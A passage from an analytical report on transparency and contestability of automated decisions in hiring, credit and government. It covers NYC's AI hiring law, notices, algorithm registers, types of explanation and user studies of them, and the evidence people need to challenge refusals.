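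Some of the 95% may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. A missing notice can mean that an employer uses no such software, reads the rules narrowly, has never heard of the law, or emails its notices to applicants, which the students would have missed because they did not apply for jobs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the employers without visible notices have to comply, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance."

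The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old. Disclosures increased later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 116 bias audits published by early November 2024, but they also report that the audits were very hard to find.

Enforcement depended on complaints, which made the problem worse because a job seeker can complain about a missing notice only after learning about the tool in some other way. When the researchers published, they knew of no complaint to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. A complaint might not have got far. In a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*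 (2026). The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Neither step stops employers from deciding for themselves whether they are covered. Consumer Reports describes the researchers' proposal that the law should apply to any tool that performs a given function, such as ranking applicants, however much the employer relies on it. An outsider could then judge more easily whether a notice is missing.

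### Notice before use

A pre-use notice tells people about an automated system before it assesses them. New York requires one, and Colorado will from January 2027. Illinois has required one in employment since January 2026, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). Such a notice can reach everyone who applies, including people who will never hear back, but not people who never saw the advert.

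The reading skill people need to find the notice depends on where the deployer puts it. Finding one plain sentence beside the "Apply" button is a Level 1 literacy task, like finding "30 days" in the bank's letter. Picking the right document out of a page of legal disclosures is closer to Level 3, which fewer than half of adults reach. Even trained university students made many mistakes on that task.

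Notice before use helps people avoid a system more than it helps them challenge it. In the Greenhouse survey, 38% of American candidates said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview. Candidates who withdraw lose their chance at the job, and Local Law 144 requires employers to offer another form of assessment only where some other law already does. Candidates who stay have no decision to contest yet, and if they are rejected weeks later, they will have to remember the notice.

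### When notices arrive too often to read

Privacy law shows what can happen when notices multiply. It relies on people reading how each company uses their data and then deciding whether to accept. *Null Compliance* cites a 2008 estimate by McDonald and Cranor that this would take each person hundreds of hours a year. Many employers now put information about automated decisions in the privacy policy on their career sites, but a recruiter told Revealing Reality that few candidates read it.

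The same could happen to notices about automated decisions. If most large employers use software and say so in every job advert, the notices no longer help candidates choose between them. Vague wording makes this worse, because a company that writes "we may use automated tools" is covered whatever it does, and applicants learn nothing about their own application.

Fewer notices would help, but a threshold such as New York's is a poor way to reduce them because it lets the deployer choose which notices to omit. Deployers could instead send notices only when a system has affected a result, or keep the earlier notice to one sentence and give the details only to people who are refused.

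### Notice with the refusal

The bank's letter is a notice of this kind. It reaches people when they have a reason to read it. It can also state that a system was involved in their case, whereas an earlier notice can only describe what usually happens. A person who sends 50 applications and gets three written refusals would have at most three of these notices to read. If the deployer mentions the system in a short sentence near the top, the reader needs no more than Level 1 literacy. Colorado lets deployers send the description of the system's role weeks after the refusal, when some people will have stopped thinking about the decision.

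The weakness of this notice is that it is sent only with a refusal. It misses job applicants who never hear back, and it may miss people whose result looks like good news, such as a borrower who gets a loan but at a higher interest rate because of a low score. A law could close much of the first gap by requiring employers to tell every applicant the outcome by a fixed date. Employers already have applicants' email addresses, and the software that ranks the applications could send the messages. To close the second gap, the law would have to count worse terms as an adverse outcome.

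A refusal notice also depends on the deployer acknowledging that the system affected the decision. A bank that treats its score only as advice to staff may not mention it. People cannot detect these omissions from the letters alone, which is one argument for also keeping a public list of automated systems.

### Public registers of government systems

Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish registers of the algorithms they use, and Canada's federal government followed in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries in the Canadian register. The entries come from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems are for government staff, so people outside government would rarely come across them directly.

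The register gives each system's name, purpose, developer and data sources, among other things. It has little information on what staff do with the output, how often the system is wrong or how to challenge a result. About a quarter of the entries do not specify the data used. One entry describes Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data. A traveller questioned at the border can learn from the register that the tool exists, but not whether officers must act on a flag or can treat it as a hint.

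A person may also fail to find the system. Lawyers and researchers have written widely about Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department uses in processing visas and permits for study and work. A search of the register for that name finds nothing. The department may have listed the tool under another name, but that would hardly help a refused student who knows only "Chinook".

Das and colleagues examined the text of the register but did not watch members of the public use it, so they do not show how many people could find an entry that concerned them. The task looks hard, because a person must first suspect that a system was involved, then know which agency runs it, and then match their own case to one of hundreds of short technical descriptions. That takes at least Level 3 literacy. In practice, registers mainly serve journalists, researchers and advisers, who can search them on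 other people's behalf. They generally do not cover private deployers, though *Null Compliance* proposes a central database for New York's bias audits.

A register could serve affected people better if refusal letters pointed to it. Canada's register already gives each system an ID number. A department could print that number in the letter, with a link to an entry that explains what the system does, what staff may overrule and where to appeal. The reader would then not have to search through 409 entries.

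## Understanding the explanation

An applicant who knows a system was involved still has to find out why it refused them. The debt rule in the bank's letter is easy to follow, but the letter does not explain the score of 48. The bank could explain the score in several ways, and what the applicant can learn depends on the explanation it chooses.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the bank's model calculates the score from four inputs: monthly debt payments, the number of unpaid loans, the share of past payments made on time, and the time since the applicant last asked for credit. The numbers below are illustrative.

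**Feature importance.** A feature-importance explanation lists or charts how much each input raised or lowered one person's result. A popular method, SHAP, compares a credit applicant with an average one and divides the difference in their scores among the inputs. If the average applicant scores 56, the chart might give −7 for debt payments, −3 for a recent credit application, −2 for unpaid loans and +4 for punctual payments, which brings the score to 48. The applicant can see that debt payments lowered the score most, and so which of the bank's records to check first. The chart does not show how the score would change if those payments fell. The −7 comes from a comparison with an average applicant, so cutting the payments by a particular amount would not necessarily add seven points.

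A point counterfactual gives one exact set of values that would have changed the result. "Pay 72 a month less" is an example, and it could mislead this applicant because it covers only the debt limit. The score might still be 49, in which case the bank would refuse again. A counterfactual that covered both grounds for refusal would still not show which input mattered most, because the algorithms that produce counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change that works, and that may be a change to a minor input.

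An **interval counterfactual** gives a range, such as "any ratio up to 40%". An applicant who knows that their true ratio is 38% can see that the debt rule no longer justifies a refusal. For a complex model, the explanation usually gives a range for each of several inputs, often with both a lower and an upper limit, and acceptance is certain only if every input is inside its range. Some applications outside the ranges would also succeed, so the ranges are not the model's full rule.

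A **one-input chart**, which researchers call an individual conditional expectation (ICE) chart, traces how one person's score would change if a single input took other values and the rest stayed the same. Suppose the line for debt payments shows a score of 48 at the recorded 1,032 a month and 50 at 930. The applicant, whose real payments are 912, can see that the corrected figure would lift the score just over 50. Of the four kinds, this one best connects the bank's error with the refusal. But the repaid loan probably also counts as an unpaid loan in another input, which the chart keeps at its old value, so only a fresh calculation gives the corrected score.

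In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi worked out which questions people can settle with feature importance, point counterfactuals and one-input charts. The table extends their reasoning to interval counterfactuals.

| Question about the score | Feature importance | Point counterfactual | Interval counterfactual | One-input chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered most? | Yes | No | No | No |
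| Did this input raise or lower my score? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Would my score rise if this input went up? | No | No | No | Yes |
| What could I change to be accepted? | No | Yes, one option | Yes, a range of options | Yes, if that input alone is enough |
| Does the same hold for other applicants? | No | No | No | No |

The applicant also cannot use any of the four to find out whether the bank's records are right. The algorithm starts from those records, so if the bank still lists a repaid loan as unpaid, the algorithm treats it as a real debt.

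### What people get right

Cheng, Wang and colleagues ran one of the earlier experiments with people who were not algorithm experts, reported in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019). They asked 199 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to work out how an algorithm used 15 facts about each student to decide on applications to a master's programme. A control group saw only the list of facts, while the other participants saw student profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Some of those participants could change a student's details and watch the decision change, and some had a chart of how the weighted facts added up.

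Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of two improvements would help a student more. The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers. People who browsed fixed profiles without the chart averaged 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had only the chart averaged 6.0, those who could only change details averaged 6.9, and those who had the chart and could change details averaged 7.5. Being able to change details added about two correct answers but took almost five extra minutes. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

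Later experiments turned to counterfactuals, and the clearest result comes from comparing single values with ranges. For *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) recruited 252 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to play rejected loan applicants. Half saw one set of values that would have led to approval, and the other half saw a range for each value, which the researchers call a "region". The 12 questions covered three tasks: choosing the change most likely to get an application approved, predicting whether a new application would succeed, and identifying which value in an approved application was closest to the point where the application would be rejected again.

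People given ranges averaged 9.2 correct answers, and people given single points averaged 5.5. Someone guessing would have scored about 4.3, assuming the researchers counted either of the two "accepted" answers as a correct prediction of acceptance. People given single points therefore did only a little better than guessing.

Participants' comments help to explain the gap. Of the 125 people given points, 45 judged an application by how close its figures were to the example, although a nearby application can fail and a distant one can succeed. Of the 127 people given ranges, 59 checked whether each figure fell inside its range. The researchers also compared tables, written sentences and number lines, and found no significant difference in understanding, but people answered the questions in about six minutes with number lines and about eight with sentences.

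Part of the gap comes from the information people had, not how well they read it. Those shown a single point could not see where the approved range ended, so they had little basis for judging which value was near the edge. The gap may also be smaller for a simple limit like the bank's 40% rule, because almost everyone assumes that lower debt is safer. In the experiment, by contrast, some explanations advised people to earn less or borrow more. Of the 252 participants, 69 were confused about why the algorithm picked the values it did.

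*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, gives weaker support for ranges. They asked 236 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group got only the AI's prediction, and the other three each also got one kind of explanation: feature importance, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. Only the interval group came significantly closer to the true prices than the group without explanations, and its lead over the other two explanation groups could be due to chance. In a later round, participants had to predict what the AI would estimate, and no kind of explanation helped significantly. That round is more relevant to refused applicants, who need to understand the system. The results show only that intervals are better than no explanation, though Röber and colleagues call them clearly superior.

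The evidence on how point counterfactuals compare with feature importance is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a loan-approval study, reports that people understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, in which both kinds of explanation improved understanding by similar amounts. They also cite work suggesting that several example points help more than one, and that people understand counterfactuals about categories better than those about quantities.

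These results matter for the law because the EU Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation. A bank could follow that suggestion by giving a single counterfactual point, but VanNostrand's participants were close to guessing when they received explanations in that form.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can read a chart correctly and still draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for both. They showed each of 200 people four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts disease risk: a chart of how important each input was to the model overall, a map of how two inputs change the prediction, a counterfactual, and the structure of the complete model. They then asked people to mark statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation.

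When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, 85% of people judged the statement correctly with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. The result for the complete model fits the Court of Justice's view that giving someone a complex formula does not explain a decision. When the explanation did not settle the matter, people did much worse. Even with counterfactuals, where they did best, only 39% recognised that they could not tell, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. People read the map and the importance chart most accurately, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from these two most often.

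In the 2026 study of how this happens, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning and had all applied for a credit card. The case was similar to the bank's letter. A fictional applicant, Alex, had asked for a higher credit limit and was refused after scoring 31 on a scale of 0 to 100, where any score below 50 meant refusal. Participants studied one explanation at a time and answered four questions about it, including some that the explanation could not answer.

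They rarely noticed which ones. All nine tried to rank the inputs from the one-input charts, typically by assuming the steepest line belonged to the most important input. Seven assumed the inputs in a counterfactual had mattered most. With feature importance, four thought an input with a negative bar needed to go up. This would be bad advice for the bank's applicant, whose debt payments have a negative bar because they are too high.

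A simplified explanation leaves out how the algorithm produced it. This does no harm until a reader asks a question whose answer depends on the missing part. The reader then fills the gap with a plausible guess. The researchers call such explanations "leaky".

Giving people more explanations did not fix this. When participants saw all three kinds of explanation side by side, they tended to settle on the one they found most intuitive and either use the others as confirmation or ignore them. A chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation did not reliably correct them either. One participant read about feature importance but still treated the inputs in the counterfactual as the important ones.

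### A chatbot that explains the limits

Xuan and colleagues then built a different chatbot to correct such misreadings, not only to supply more explanations. A deployer would have to install it, because it needs access to the model. It works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies what the person wants to know.
2. It compares the question with a written description of what the explanation on the screen can and cannot show.
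3. If the explanation cannot settle the question, the chatbot explains why.
4. It then brings up a kind of explanation that can, and leaves the first one on the screen for comparison.

The language model handles the conversation, while ordinary programs calculate every number and chart from the scoring model. This design differs from asking a language model to explain its own answer, which the Dutch regulator's draft advises against. The language model can still misunderstand a question. In a manual check of 100 questions, it chose the right calculation for 83.

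Steps 3 and 4 draw on research about misconceptions. People often keep a mistaken belief after reading the correct information, and they are more likely to revise it when a text names the mistake, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative.

The researchers tested the chatbot on 316 Prolific participants. Half worked with feature importance and half with one-input charts. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed, another also had a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and another had the full version. Participants in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two example applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanation, and for the other six the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

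| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that explains the limits | Chatbot that also supplies the missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all ten questions | 49% | 62% | 76% |
| Feature importance, the six it cannot settle | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| One-input chart, all ten questions | 40% | 49% | 72% |
| One-input chart, the six it cannot settle | 16% | 34% | 61% |

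Without a chatbot, people hardly noticed the limits. Most of the questions had three or four answers, so someone clicking at random would have chosen "cannot tell" about a quarter of the time. People shown feature importance did about as well as chance, and people shown one-input charts did worse.

The full chatbot also raised people's scores on the questions that the explanation could settle, from 68% to 80% with feature importance. It therefore did not simply make them cautious, since answering "cannot tell" to everything would have lowered their scores on these questions.

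The overall figures for feature importance do not quite match the figures for the two sets of questions. Combining 68% on four questions with 29% on six gives about 44% instead of 49%, and the same calculation for the full chatbot gives about 72% instead of 76%. The improvement is about 27 percentage points either way.

There are stronger reasons to expect smaller gains in practice. The instructions told the chatbot groups that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and suggested questions for doing so. This prepared them well for a test in which "cannot tell" was the right answer six times out of ten. The preparation does not account for the whole effect, because the group with the limited chatbot had it too, and the group with the full version still scored 16 points higher with feature importance and 26 points higher with the charts. But participants were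 also paid to ask questions. They asked about 12 on average and spent around seven minutes with the chatbot, while a refused applicant might ask one question or none. The test also came straight afterwards, so it did not show how much people would remember when they wrote an appeal a week later.

In the experiment, about 78% of participants' questions went beyond the explanation in front of them. When that explanation was feature importance, the most common of these questions was what the applicant could change. *Information That Matters* (2024) argues more generally that a good explanation matches what its readers need to know, which varies with their role and knowledge. A bank that sends refused applicants only a feature-importance chart therefore leaves out something many of them will ask about.

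A chatbot like this could also recalculate a score after several inputs change at once, which none of the four kinds of explanation can do. If the applicant asked what the score would be without the repaid loan, the chatbot could lower the debt payments and the number of unpaid loans together. Cheng's participants learned most when they could change the inputs themselves, which suggests that people would use this feature well. A bank worried about customers probing its model could limit how many changes each person can try.

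### Feeling informed and being informed

Several of the experiments compared what people felt they understood with what they actually understood, and the two often differed. A deployer that asks customers whether its explanations are clear may therefore not find out whether they work.

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without explanations and then with one of three kinds. The managers represent staff who use such a system, not the people it ranks. Every kind of explanation raised their ratings of the dashboard's clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but their answers to five factual questions mostly did not improve. A summary of the ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of AI knowledge. Counterfactual explanations lowered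 the scores of managers who rated their own AI knowledge as low, from 2.9 to 2.4 correct answers.

The only group that gained was managers who rated their AI knowledge as high. They went from 2.0 to 3.4 correct answers when they saw a list of important features. But they had started well below the comparable groups, so some of the rise may be a return to normal.

People can also understand an explanation better without feeling that they do. Cheng's chart of the algorithm's inner workings raised scores by about one correct answer out of 12, but people didn't feel that they understood more. In the 2026 chatbot experiment, accuracy rose by roughly 30 percentage points, and people found the explanations no easier to understand. Those who learned only about the limits of feature importance understood the chart better than people who had no chatbot but rated it as less detailed, so a bank that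 relied on that rating would have kept the version that misled more people.

Misplaced confidence is the more serious problem for someone deciding whether to challenge a refusal. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people who wrongly thought feature importance settled a question were more confident than people who realised it did not. Röber's interval group let the AI decide more often than the group without explanations, although it was no better at predicting the AI's answers. VanNostrand and colleagues also describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour but made them worse at spotting its mistakes.

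These findings suggest one way the bank's letter could mislead the applicant. The applicant sees a bar of −7 beside "debt payments", concludes that the debts are too high, and starts saving. The chart explains the score correctly, but it also makes the bank's figure for those payments look like a fact, so the applicant may not think to check it.

VanNostrand's own results are more reassuring. People given ranges felt they understood more, were more confident and scored higher. Across all participants, self-rated understanding and confidence together explained about a quarter of the variation in scores. But none of the 12 questions offered "cannot tell" as an answer, and people in the other experiments overrated themselves on questions that did. Deployers who test their explanations should include some questions that the explanation cannot settle.

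### Who took part

Participants in these experiments differ from the people who receive refusals, mostly in ways that make the results better than they would be in real use.

None of the experiments set out to recruit adults with low foundational skills, and participants' education, a rough proxy for skills, suggests that these adults were greatly underrepresented. Only three of Röber's 236 participants had stopped at high school, and nearly all the others had a degree. In VanNostrand's sample, 27 of 252 participants had a high school education or less, and more than half had at least a bachelor's degree. The OECD finds low skills most often among adults who did not finish high school, and they made up four of the 200 participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. The 2026 chatbot study does not report education.

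Recruitment narrows the samples further. The chatbot study admitted only people with a desktop computer and a 95% approval rating on earlier tasks. VanNostrand and colleagues required first-language English and at least 100 completed tasks, so their participants had practice reading instructions on a screen. The researchers also dropped the few people who failed attention checks or several simple questions about the instructions. These checks are meant to remove careless answers, but they can also remove people who have trouble reading. There were also few older people, with nine participants aged 65 or over in VanNostrand's study.

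*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) compared text, dialogue and interactive explanations of a high-risk system in a study of 30 people, including some affected by algorithmic decisions. A qualitative study of that size can show how people reason, but not what share of people would understand a refusal.

These success rates are therefore probably higher than refused applicants in general would achieve. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants with more education understood more, and in Cheng's experiment a bachelor's degree was associated with about one more correct answer out of 12. Noticing that a chart does not support a conclusion is similar to a Level 3 numeracy task, and fewer than half of adults reach that level. If most people in these better-educated samples missed the limits of an explanation, adults at Level 1 are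 unlikely to do better.

It is less certain whether better designs would help those adults. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of their displays depended on education. Kalff and Simbeck found that knowledge of AI did matter, since counterfactuals confused the people who knew least. The chatbot adds another difficulty because people have to read its replies and decide what to ask next. *What We Know About Users with Limited Literacy Skills*, guidance from the US government's Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, explains that readers must first decode the words and then work out what the text means, and that literacy affects almost every part of using the web. The chatbot study offered suggested questions that people can click on, which would remove some of the typing but not the reading.

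Real applicants also have advantages that the participants lacked, because they know their own finances, care about the result and have days instead of minutes. Someone who repaid a loan last year may notice a wrong total that a stranger playing "Alex" could not. None of these experiments tested whether applicants catch such errors, because the participants judged invented cases and had no records of their own to check.

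Until someone tests explanations with adults who have low skills, the safest approach is to leave readers as little as possible to work out. The bank could combine its two rules and write: "We would have approved your request if your debt payments had been 930 a month or less. We counted 1,032." This is an interval counterfactual in a unit that customers can find on a bank statement, with no percentage, score or chart to read too much into. An applicant who knows that the payments come to 912 only has to compare whole numbers, which even adults below Level 1 can usually do.

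## Showing that the decision is wrong

An applicant can fully understand the bank's explanation and still be unable to show that the decision is wrong. The 43% ratio in the letter follows correctly from the bank's figures, and so does the counterfactual that lower payments would have changed the decision. The mistake is in the figures, which still include a loan the applicant has repaid. Without that loan, the ratio is 38%.

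Applicants who spot the wrong total still have to persuade the bank, which can reply that its records show payments of 1,032 a month. To answer that, they need to know which loan the bank has wrong and have a document showing that they repaid it. Besides an explanation of the deployer's reasons, people therefore need evidence that lets someone else check whether the deployer was right.

### Four grounds for a challenge

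People can argue that a decision is wrong on four main grounds, which need different evidence.

| Ground | Example at the bank | Evidence | Can one person gather it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The bank counts a repaid loan | The bank's list of loans and proof of repayment | Yes, if the bank hands over the list |
| A relevant fact left out | The applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job | The contract, and a reason why it matters | Yes |
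| An unjustified rule | The 40% limit excludes people who would repay | Repayment records of many borrowers on both sides of the limit | No |
| Unlawful discrimination | Women get lower scores than men with the same finances | Results for many men and women, or a rerun of one case with only the sex changed | Only with access to the system |

Comparison is hard for an individual because one refusal looks the same whether the rule is good or bad. To argue that the 40% limit is too strict, the applicant would have to show that people at 43% repay about as reliably as people at 38%. Only lenders hold repayment records, and these are incomplete because a bank that refuses everyone above 40% never learns how those people would have repaid.

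Discrimination can be just as hard to detect. Suppose the bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women with similar finances. A study would need about 390 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, so an applicant can't reliably detect it by comparing letters with a few friends. Occasionally the deployer's own explanation reveals the discrimination, as it did for the Finnish borrower who learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman.

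### What an explanation can prove

Two philosophical papers from 2026 examine how far explanations can support a challenge. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the deployer's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know who will, so it estimates each person's chance of repaying from facts such as income and debts, and lends if the chance is above a cut-off, τ. This gives three decisions about the same applicant, which may differ:

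- The normatively correct decision is to lend if the person will in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if p(x) > τ, where x stands for the true facts the bank considers and p(x) for the true chance of repayment given those facts.
- The actual decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ stands for the facts in the bank's records and p̂ for its model's estimate.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. An epistemic error comes from either a bad estimate by the model or a mistake in the records, as with the repaid loan. The applicant can therefore accept the bank's 40% limit and its scoring model and still demand a different answer. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this definition partly because most disputes end in negotiation, where a deployer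 has reason to give way once someone shows that it broke its own standards.

Explanations on their own rarely show that a decision is wrong. People usually judge them by rules of thumb, such as "similar applicants should get the same answer" or "asking for a bigger loan should not help". When an explanation breaks a sound rule, the model has made a mistake, but perhaps in somebody else's case. Suppose a bank lends only to people rated at 50% or above, and its faulty model doubles every low estimate. An applicant whose true chance of repaying is 20% is rated at 40% and refused. A very similar person, whose true chance is 26%, is rated at 52% and approved. The applicant can rightly complain that the two cases should have ended the same way, but the bank should have refused both.

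Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar oddity in a model they trained on 1,000 real German credit records. It refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The model is clearly wrong somewhere near this person, but it may have been right to refuse 1,344 and wrong to approve 1,382. Banks' models should produce fewer such cases, because this one was a decision tree grown without a size limit. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been right for 70%.

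The bank's letter does not provide even this weak signal. Nobody finds it strange that lower debts would have helped.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a deployer to reverse a decision by its own standards.

Proof that the bank used wrong data is the most useful kind of proof to the applicant. If the bank's model is right, and it gives a different answer for the true facts than for the recorded ones, then the original decision was epistemically incorrect. The bank can hardly dispute the first condition without arguing that its own model is unreliable. For the debt limit, the applicant can complete this proof alone, with a list of loans, a bank statement and a calculator. For the score, the applicant can show that the bank entered wrong data, but only running the model can show whether the right data would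 raise the score from 48 to 50.

A person can also show that a decision is wrong by presenting a fact that the system never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. These can overturn the result even if the software judged correctly from the answers alone. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who makes the best use of extra facts will not, on average, make more mistakes than one who ignores them. In practice, when an applicant shows a bank a signed job contract, the bank has no model that takes it as an input, so a member of staff has to weigh it and the applicant has to explain why it matters.

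The last kind comes from the arbitrary choices in building a model, such as the random numbers that start its training. If the bank retrained its model with different choices, the new model could be equally accurate overall but disagree about some applicants. Suppose that 70 out of 100 equally good models would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve. Whatever the correct answer is, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person. Freiesleben and colleagues treat that share as a lower limit on the probability that the decision is incorrect, and want deployers to report it. But the figure describes the error rate of the whole set of models. If the correct answer is to refuse, the 30 approving models are wrong and the bank's refusal is right. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to review a case but not to reverse the decision. An applicant could not discover the disagreement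 anyway, since only the bank can train the other models.

### Enough for a review

An explanation's usefulness also depends on what it has to achieve. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They require only that this information show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but may not be enough to overturn the decision.

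By this lower standard, some counterfactuals are enough. If a job applicant can show that changing only their race would have led to an interview, the employer should have to review the rejection. The objection is that race made a difference at all, so it does not matter whether the model predicted job performance accurately. This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set discrimination aside to focus on factual errors.

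Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, an American job seeker with bipolar disorder, did badly in a personality test that employers used for low-skilled service jobs. "You would have got an interview with a better test result" supports a complaint only if there is also proof that the disorder lowered his result and had little to do with the work. Reports from Behm's earlier jobs could help prove the second point, but another applicant with the same test result might have no such reports.

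The applicant also needs to receive the right counterfactual. Many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, and the deployer chooses which to send. The bank could write "you would have met the limit with an income of 2,580", which is correct because 1,032 is 40% of 2,580. The applicant would think about earning more and never look at the loans. Huang and Grote describe almost the same situation. In their invented example, a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, Aisha. If the bank tells her the highest ratio it accepts, she can calculate that she is already below it. But such errors are more or less random, so nothing ensures that she will receive the counterfactual that exposes the error in her case.

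They conclude that the bank should show people the records it holds about them, ask whether the records are correct, and run the case again after any correction. That seems right for the refusal letter too. Applicants need very little skill to check a list such as "car loan, 350 a month" and "kitchen loan, 120 a month", and checking it can reveal errors that neither they nor the bank suspected.

### What happened in 168 legal cases

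In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) looked for signs that evidence affects the outcome of real disputes. The study covers 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in areas including employment, housing, health care, benefits and credit. Stewart counted challengers as having full access to evidence if they obtained the input data, the system's outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases, and partial access if they obtained the outputs or enough data to infer a pattern. A win meant a judgment, court order or regulator's finding against the deployer, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

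| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open | Share of resolved cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers who had some evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those who had none won one of 11. That one win was against a Californian system that locked large numbers of people out of their unemployment benefits, and the state reversed the lockouts after a public outcry. The six cases lost despite full access to evidence were all claims against online platforms, which US law largely shields from liability for what their users post.

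The quality of the deployer's explanation made no visible difference. Among challengers with evidence, 94% won whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

These figures cannot show that evidence causes people to win, and Stewart does not argue that they do. The study names five ways in which the selection of cases could produce the pattern:

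- Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many challenges without evidence never reach a court.
- People who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case.
- Deployers often settle when damaging documents are about to come out.
- Experienced lawyers choose cases they expect to win, and judges may grant access more readily in cases they find convincing.
- Strong cases may both obtain evidence and succeed, with neither causing the other.

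The coding adds to the doubt. Stewart classified every case alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, the classifications of access to evidence matched 94% of the time, but this doesn't show that other coders would agree. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers who could make a specific, testable claim as having partial access and those with only a general complaint as having none, so the measure of access partly reflects how good the complaint was.

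Some of the losses also had little to do with evidence, including three cases in which Uber and Lyft drivers lost because of arbitration agreements. The number of resolved cases without evidence varies from 11 in the main results to 13 in a later table and 14 in the list of cases. The list counts three cases as having no evidence, but the text describes them as lost despite evidence. On any of these counts, only one challenger without evidence won, so the main contrast holds, but it rests on very few cases.

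The bank's applicant would probably not appear in such a study, since a dispute over a credit limit is unlikely to go to court or end in a $50,000 settlement. The cases are most useful for showing who gets evidence. Government agencies had evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while challengers with a private lawyer or no lawyer lacked it in 9 of 32.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes letting people rerun the system with changed inputs, so that they can get evidence without a lawsuit. Anyone who receives an unfavourable decision in which an algorithm played a material part could ask for access within 30 days. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case and see the score for each, how uncertain it is, and how it ranks against other people's. The deployer would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not, the law would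 presume in the person's favour. Freiesleben and colleagues call a similar idea "what-if" access. Huang and Grote also want applicants to choose their own queries, instead of the bank deciding what to vary as it does with an ordinary counterfactual.

The applicant would need only one query, with the repaid loan removed from the record. A score of 50 or more would complete the case against the refusal. A score of 49 would show that correcting the record was not enough to get the higher limit.

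Testing for discrimination takes more queries. In Stewart's invented example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. Changing only her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, and changing only her name to "Michael Gordon" raises it to 0.58. Someone could appeal if a change that should be irrelevant moved them across the pass mark or shifted their ranking by more than 15 percentile points. Smaller shifts would also be grounds for appeal if the person was close to the pass mark, or if at least three changes fitted a known pattern of discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

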